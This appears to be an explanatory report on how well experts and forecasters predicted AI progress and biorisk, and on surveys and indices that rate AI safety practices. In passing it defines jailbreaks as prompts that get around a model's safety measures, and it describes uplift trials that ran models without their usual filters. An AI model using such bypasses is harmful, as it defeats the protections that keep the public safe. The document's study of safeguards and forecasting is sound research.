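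Other forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that superforecasters on the Hypermind platform were furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, so in this case one well-informed specialist did about as well as a good crowd and better than a panel of superforecasters.

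In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd had also expected slower progress than occurred.

### The specialists who did worst

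How much a developer should spend on stopping its models from helping people make biological weapons depends partly on how much the models can help. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, studied this in a summer 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading language models, which ran without their usual safety filters.

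The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 participants without models completed all three (6.6 percent), compared with four of the 77 with models (5.2 percent).

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were out.

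| | Success without models | Success with models | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The other 30 respondents were biosecurity experts, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. A developer that deferred to the virologists would therefore have done worse than one that used the whole panel's median, and one that used the superforecasters' median would have done better still. But all the groups' medians were too high, so no average of them could have been right.

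The differences between the groups are uncertain because the samples were small. In the strongest comparison, the virologists' median for participants with models was 40 percent and everyone else's was 20 percent, with a p-value of 0.065. If virologists did not really differ from the others, a gap at least that large would still appear about 6.5 percent of the time. The other comparisons had p-values from 0.179 to 0.727, so no comparison met the usual threshold of 0.05. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their respondents at random, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75 percent of the time.

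Parry and colleagues also ranked respondents on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If virologists had been as likely as anyone else to rank highly, there would be only about a 1.5 percent chance that none of them made the top 15. This test was chosen after seeing the ranking, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. It is still fairly good evidence that the virologists forecast this trial badly, but it covers only one trial, and someone who overestimated beginners' skills would probably get many of the 12 questions wrong for that same reason.

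The virologists' largest mistake was to overestimate beginners. They expected 30 percent to succeed without AI, more than four times the actual rate. But their median forecasts with and without AI differed by 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8, though this difference is only a rough guide to the effect a typical respondent expected. Perhaps virologists underestimate how hard their routine procedures are for beginners. Someone who trains beginners might have been a better choice of specialist, because knowing how to grow cells is different from knowing how often beginners fail at it.

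The trial does not show which group judged the models' effect better, because only nine people completed all three tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that models could have made success anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times as likely. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that models would double the chance of success, and the virologists' imply that they would raise it by a third. Both are well within that range. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase, but the data were also compatible with no effect. Participants with models got further through most of the procedures. The trial provides firmer evidence about overall success rates. Given the sample sizes, the true rate was probably between 3 and 15 percent without models and between 2 and 13 percent with them, far below the virologists' forecasts.

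The forecasters expected too much of AI in this trial, after expecting too little in the tournament. Writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Forecasters who knew of such results may have expected beginners to benefit more than they did. A developer therefore can't correct expert forecasts about AI by always adjusting them upwards, because forecasts of practical effects may need lowering even when forecasts of test scores need raising.

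The trial may also understate what models could do outside it. As METR points out, people may need longer to learn to use a model well, and 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find mistakes. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and today's models are far more capable.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to believe about catastrophe?

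Nobody can yet score forecasts of a catastrophe in 2100, so one way to choose which forecasters to rely on is by their accuracy about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

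There is probably no strong relationship between short-term scores and long-term estimates, because with 169 participants even a correlation of about 0.15 would normally be statistically significant. But 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which would make any real relationship look weaker. Some long-term estimates may also be better than others, even though the short-term scores don't show which.

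The forecasts about the laboratory trial support the same conclusion. Parry and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that in 2028 an outbreak caused by people, accidentally or deliberately, would kill at least 100,000 or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of respondents ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, the median was 0.18 percent, and the middle half still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a more than 70-fold difference.

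After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 percent and the range narrowed considerably. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from conformity rather than the evidence.

Estimates of very small risks also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the form of the question. Their estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples. Those graduates were not experts, but the survey also found that wording substantially affected AI researchers' answers, and it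 warns that these researchers may not be accurate forecasters. If everyone on a panel answers the same badly worded question, their answers will share the bias it introduces.

### A standing panel on AI

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about AI every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent for a year of the US intelligence tournament, which was mainly about geopolitics.

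Only some of the experts work directly on AI. Of the 277 who answered the survey in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Changing this mix would probably make little difference to the panel's median, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between these groups' forecasts. Individual experts disagreed much more than the groups did, and differences between them made up 51 percent of the total variation in forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

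Most of the panel's questions won't be resolved for years, but AI has already advanced faster than the panel predicted in some of its forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

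In the panel's second survey, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 percent. A year later, OpenAI published a solution by a large team of AI agents to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). Spreading a 60 percent chance evenly over the years to 2040 gives only about 6 percent for the first year. The median expert was correct that a solution by 2040 was more likely than not, but most of the experts had probably expected it to take much longer.

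Early results like these exaggerate how often experts predict milestones too late. If an expert predicts that AI will reach a milestone in 2030, the forecast can be shown to be too late in 2026, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2030 has passed. A fair score has to wait until the predicted dates have passed.

The panel nevertheless now expects more from AI. In spring 2026 it again answered a question from its first survey, which asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.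 The gap between the two groups narrowed over nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more.

The same survey asked when most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required an affordable commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. With the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century included, the experts' answers imply that the overall probability passes 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

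AI systems nearly reached another forecast level while the survey was still open. Experts forecast the length of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system could complete 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected this to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

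Mistakes about the speed of progress carry over into estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5 percent if it is rapid. An expert with these estimates who shifts 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises their overall estimate by 0.4 percentage points. If a panel's members share a bias about the speed of progress, their overall risk estimates will therefore be biased too, even if their conditional estimates are right.

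That survey also shows how much the outcome of a forecast can depend on how the event is defined. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

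### A small group revises its dates

The AI Futures Project is a much smaller group of specialists, known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75 percent. The project had expected too much progress in a period when most larger panels expected too little. If the truth lay between the two sets of forecasts, as this suggests, some average of them may well have been more accurate than either.

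The group moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead again shortened their timelines slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

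The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

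Lifland and colleagues' main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent. They conclude that the model was wrong, but METR's estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the total speed-up.

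Several methods of estimating when AI will replace the best researchers mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures and developers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. If those sources are exaggerated, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when they are responding to the same source. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people reconsidered their timelines after the METR report. He agrees with the direction of these changes and thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, but he puts the chance of AI replacing the best researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. The revisions may all be justified, but treating each as separate evidence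 would count the METR report many times.

LEAP's members answered half a year before the METR report and used a different definition, but the gap between their forecast and the AI Futures Project's is still very large. A developer that averaged the two dates, 2027 and 2050, would plan for about 2038, which neither group thinks is the most likely date. It would do better to average the groups' probabilities. If it weighted them equally, and took the AI Futures Project's probability as 50 percent and LEAP's as close to zero, it would put the chance of AI automating all white-collar work before 2028 at about 25 percent. That is high enough to affect which safeguards it starts building now, since some take months to develop.

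## What have expert panels said about AI safety practices?

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. They rated how strongly they agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should follow each of up to 50 practices, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Half of them finished within 11 minutes.

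Respondents agreed with almost all of the practices. On average, 85.2 percent agreed with each practice and 4.6 percent disagreed. The table shows the five practices with the highest mean ratings and the five with the lowest.

| Practice | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.8 |
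| Restrict how people can use a model | 1.8 |
| Have testers attack the model to find flaws (red teaming) | 1.8 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notify affected parties | 0.9 |
| Let other AI companies scrutinise a model | 0.7 |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

Each of the top five practices had the support of 98 percent of respondents. Notifying other companies was the only practice without majority support. About 42 percent agreed with it, 13 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or said they didn't know.

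AI company staff gave the highest mean rating, 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The differences between company staff and each of the other groups were statistically significant, but the test treated every rating as a separate observation. All 2,285 ratings came from 51 people, and someone who readily agrees with one statement probably readily agrees with others, so the evidence for a real gap is weaker than the test suggests. The sectors did not differ significantly on any single practice.

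Company staff supported some practices less than other respondents did. They rated pausing development if tests reveal dangerous capabilities at 1.4, while everyone else rated it at 1.9. They rated notifying a government before deployment at 0.5, while academics rated it at 1.5. The sample included only 13 academics, so these gaps could be due to chance.

### Why agreement doesn't measure effectiveness

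The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of this survey in May 2025. Both reviewers rated the paper highly, but *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* also quotes several objections.

Schuett and colleagues' survey may have over-represented people who already favoured strict safety rules. They acknowledge that their list of experts probably leaned towards people they knew, and that it left out specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Company staff made up a large share of respondents, but this had little effect on the overall mean, which would have been about 1.35 instead of 1.39 if the three sectors had counted equally. However, if respondents in all three sectors were unusually worried about AI, reweighting the sectors would not remove that bias.

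Another objection is that the statements were too abstract to provoke disagreement. One reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product's release. The five experts in the earlier audit example could all strongly agree that companies should commission audits and still split three to two against commissioning one before the release in question. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, but they call this "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of practices that have broad support.

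The second reviewer pointed out that some statements described what AI companies were already doing or planning to do, so their employees' agreement is hardly surprising. Agreement with an existing practice also doesn't help a company decide what to do next.

Even a perfectly representative survey of this kind would not measure how much a practice reduces risk. Suppose ten experts consider two practices. All ten think the first would cut the chance of a serious incident by 2 percent. Six think the second would cut it by 40 percent, while the other four think the second would raise the chance by 5 percent. The first practice gets 100 percent agreement and the second gets 60 percent, but the experts' average estimate of the reduction is 2 percent for the first and 22 percent for the second.

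The ratings also do not measure how much each practice adds to the others. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often part of a risk assessment, so a company that already does one thoroughly may gain little from adding the other. A company that can afford only three new practices needs to know what each would add and what it would cost.

### Asking whether a practice works

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to asking about effectiveness. They asked experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as infrastructure, harm to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological or nuclear weapons, and discrimination. Of the 303 experts they approached, 76 completed the survey.

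Uuk and colleagues recommend eight of the measures. The percentages below are the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing methods | 63–83% |
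| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Governance structures such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Experts' support for filtering varied by 33 percentage points depending on the risk, while their support for whistleblower protections varied by only nine. A developer worried about one risk should therefore look at the ratings for that risk rather than a measure's overall rating, which can hide these differences.

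Each expert also chose the ten of the 27 measures that they thought would work best together, whereas the 2023 survey never required experts to leave any out. Almost two thirds included third-party audits. All eight recommended measures appeared in more than 40 percent of the lists, but that threshold is only slightly above the 37 percent expected if experts chose at random.

Giving outside researchers access to models ranked lower in these combinations than when experts rated each measure separately. Perhaps experts thought it would add little once a company had commissioned audits. Uuk and colleagues caution that such shifts could also come from inconsistent answers to a long and complicated survey.

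The survey results on checking customers' identities before giving them access to risky models show how much it matters what experts are asked. Nobody in the 2023 survey disagreed that companies should do this. In the later survey, it scored relatively low on effectiveness, and 9 percent of the experts said it was not yet feasible, more than for any other measure. Different people answered the two surveys, but the same person could consistently think that a company should do something and that it won't help much.

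The effectiveness ratings describe ideal versions of the measures. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Suppose an ideal audit would cut a risk by 40 percent, but only half of real audits get enough access to have any effect. Audits would then cut the risk by 20 percent on average, so a filter that reliably cuts it by 25 percent would be the better choice.

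In the survey, 98 percent of respondents considered third-party audits technically feasible. But Brundage and colleagues thought the top two of their four audit levels were not yet feasible in 2026. The two views are compatible if the respondents had a less demanding audit in mind.

Third-party audits and pre-deployment risk assessments ranked near the top in both surveys. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for more than half of their 27 measures, and both research teams looked for experts in much the same field. People from industry made up 17 percent of those invited to the second survey but only 8 percent (about six people) of those who completed it, so few respondents knew from experience how hard the measures are to carry out.

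Uuk and colleagues also warn that experts who agree a measure would reduce a risk do not necessarily endorse it. They may still oppose it because of its cost, which the survey did not ask about.

### Asking how far the risk would fall

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for probabilities rather than agreement. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any conditions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

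The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports these medians for the experts:

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

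Under the package of safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models closed, so that nobody could download them, and would protect them against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safety measures. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Answers in this form are much more useful than agreement ratings for comparing costs and benefits. In the influenza scenario, the package lowers the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points and removes about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the package would save at least 850 lives in expectation in 2028. A government could compare this figure with the cost of screening DNA orders, or with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

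But an AI developer can't tell from the estimate how much of the benefit would come from its own safeguards. Jailbreak protection might provide most of the benefit, or it might provide little unless the law also made it hard to order dangerous DNA. To separate these effects, the institute would need to ask about each safeguard on its own as well as about the whole package.

A conditional forecast can also overstate a safeguard's effect. If major economies have made DNA screening compulsory by 2028, they have probably taken other precautions against epidemics too. An expert asked to forecast the risk in that case may give a lower estimate partly because of those precautions. A developer or government needs to know what would happen if it added the safeguard and everything else stayed the same.

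Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Conditional forecasts are meant to remain useful even when experts get the timing this wrong. Once the condition is met, readers can ignore the predicted dates and use the experts' estimate for that scenario, which here was 1.5 percent a year.

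A later panel, which forecast the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, answered after o3 had passed the test. Yet its median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent, the same as the earlier experts' unconditional estimate, even though the later panel used a broader definition of an outbreak, which should have made its estimate higher.

The two panels consisted of different people, so perhaps the second was less worried. Or perhaps experts find a test result more alarming when they imagine it than when it has happened and nothing else has changed. The later forecasters did think that practical results would matter. Parry and colleagues report that these forecasters put the risk of an outbreak twice as high if a future trial showed that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. An institute could check whether experts stand by their conditional forecasts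 by asking the same people again after a condition has come true.

### Ranking the risks instead of the remedies

The largest of these panels focused on which risks are most serious. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 participants from 37 countries. Participants answered anonymously in three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

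The study covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Participants did this once for a business-as-usual scenario and once for a scenario in which companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

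| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive races to develop AI | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was above 10 percent for only five, though it stayed above 5 percent for all 24.

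The fall from 21.5 to about 12 percent doesn't measure how well any particular safety practice works, because nobody knows which practices the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario brief, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One may have had stronger filters in mind and another an international treaty. The researchers did not ask which mitigations would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce, so the study can't help a developer choose between an audit and a better filter.

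It is also unclear which risks would respond best. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive races, but the relative fall was larger for competitive races. Saeri and colleagues note that the risks with the highest starting estimates also had the most room to fall.

There are two reasons to treat the estimates as rough. The headline figures are arithmetic means, which a few very worried experts can raise a lot. The definition of catastrophe also covers outcomes of very different severity. A million deaths would be ten times as bad as a $100 billion loss, even if each life were valued at only $1 million. An expert who expects a huge financial loss from cyberattacks could therefore give the same answer as one who expects mass deaths.

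Saeri and colleagues add that their participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They consider the estimates consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a range wide enough to include both 12 percent and 1.2 percent.

### Specialists' ratings and everyone's concerns

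The study also asked all participants to choose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their specialty. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), concentration of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). If participants had chosen at random, 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk, so there was some agreement, but no risk was a top concern for even a third of the panel.

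This ranking differed from the specialists' severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. Specialists rated competitive races among the most severe risks, but such races were not among the five most common concerns.

One possible reason is that a different group of 34 to 163 people rated each risk. People who study a risk know more about it, but they may have chosen to study it because they already thought it was serious. If specialists in one field are generally more pessimistic than those in another, their risk will rank higher even if it is no worse. The question about concerns avoids this problem because everyone considered the same list, but this meant that most people judged many risks outside their own field. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's expertise may have stood out to them for other reasons, or that people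 cared about harms that the severity scale did not capture well.

If every participant had rated every risk, the researchers could have compared specialists with outsiders on the same question, but an already long survey would have become much longer. A practical alternative would be to have each expert also rate two or three randomly chosen risks from other fields.

The panel was clearer about who should act, giving most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. It considered users and the public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues treat the remaining disagreements about responsibility as mostly moral ones, which more data would not settle.

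### One text from more than a hundred people

Survey researchers combine experts' separate answers with a formula, while other groups of experts negotiate a text together. In April 2025, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and other organisations met in Singapore to discuss which research would do most to make AI safe. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides the research into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling those systems once they are in use.

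A planning committee wrote the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and other work. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the committee revised the text to express points of broad agreement.

This procedure can use knowledge that a rating scale would lose, because a participant who thinks a proposal is wrong can explain why, and the drafters can correct it. But nobody votes, so a reader can't see how many participants supported each point or how strongly. Suppose 90 of 100 people think one line of research is by far the most important and ten think it is a mistake, while all 100 consider another line mildly useful. A committee looking for broad agreement may drop or weaken the first and keep the second, though the first would have a much higher average rating.

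The people who write the first draft also have more influence than those who comment on it, because commenters are more likely to correct a paragraph than to notice that a whole subject is missing. Such a text is most useful to developers as a checklist of problems and methods they may have overlooked. It gives no estimate of how much any method would reduce risk.

### One grade from seven reviewers

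The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and also employs Uuk, convenes a panel that grades companies. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and "existential safety" (plans for preventing AI from causing an irreversible catastrophe). Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

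| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute averages the grades by converting them to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, then assigns the highest letter grade whose value the average reaches. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition. OpenAI would have kept its C+ if about three of its 42 grades had been one step higher, assuming the six areas count equally.

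Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within an area. This lets them use their expertise, but it also lets differences in values affect what looks like a technical grade. Two reviewers may agree on every fact about a company and still grade it differently because one cares more about its military contracts.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A score of 2.0 could come from seven reviewers who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A, three an F and one a C. A developer would want to respond differently to each. Publishing the spread of grades without names would show the difference and still protect the reviewers.

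The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence of good practice, and taking part is itself one of the Index's 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which measures its position on policy more than its safety practices. A low grade can therefore mean a company does little about safety, discloses little, or disagrees with the institute about policy.

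The comments are more useful than the grades for choosing practices. For example, the Index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group and assess the risks of using a new model internally before most of its staff have access. These recommendations are specific enough for a company to carry out and for outsiders to check, unlike the abstract statements in the 2023 survey. But the reviewers did not estimate how much either change would reduce risk.

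The Index also shows that companies may back away from a popular practice when it becomes hard to follow. Company staff in the 2023 survey gave pausing development if tests reveal dangerous capabilities a mean score of 1.4, about halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The respondents may have had no part in those decisions, but the survey included no question about whether a company should still pause if its rivals carried on.

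## Who is best placed to judge an AI safety practice?

The people who know most about a safeguard often work for the company that built it, so they have something to lose if it turns out to be weak. Outsiders usually have less at stake, but they also have less access to information about the safeguard. Five main groups can give an opinion on a developer's filter or on whether to audit it.

| Group | What they can see | What they often can't see | Interests |
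|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's safety staff | Unreleased models, training records, incidents | Other companies' systems, flaws in their own assumptions | Pay, shares, careers, pride in safeguards they built |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to show them | Anything outside the agreed scope | Future access, sometimes fees, attention for striking findings |
| Specialists in the threatened domain, such as virologists | What an attacker would have to do | How the models and safeguards behave | Funding and standing for their field |
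| Academic AI researchers | Published methods, models anyone can use | Unreleased models, internal incidents | Their own research programmes, sometimes company grants or future jobs |
| Generalist forecasters | Public evidence, how often similar things have happened | Confidential and technical detail | Accuracy scores, which barely reward good forecasts of rare or distant events |

These interests don't all favour the developer. Safety staff may get bigger budgets when risks look serious, and an evaluator gets more attention for finding a fault than for finding none. Knowing that someone has an interest is therefore not always enough to predict which way they will err.

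Expertise can be narrower than a job title suggests. Epoch AI describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions about their own sub-areas. The test's makers wanted hard questions whose answers nobody could find online, so the score doesn't mean that virologists are incompetent. But a developer that consults one virologist may miss what another knows. The virologists who forecast Active Site's trial were also being asked about beginners, whom they knew less about than viruses.

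The nonprofit SecureBio knows biology and has experience testing AI models. According to an online profile, *SecureBio*, it helped develop several of the tests that Anthropic ran on its Claude Mythos Preview model. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio is also reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. If that chapter relies on the same tests, SecureBio will partly be judging its own work.

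### What access reveals

In 2026, many outsiders underestimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the size of that speed-up affects how soon the company needs stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Anthropic's staff could see unreleased models, while someone who looked only at released ones could have argued that, apart from one jump, progress was no faster than before.

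METR reached its estimate of roughly doubled progress after Anthropic gave it internal data and interviews with staff. Averaging outsiders' earlier estimates would not have helped much, because most of those outsiders did not have that data.

But people with access can still judge badly. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. The employees had put little effort into them, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast, since an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run.

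Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

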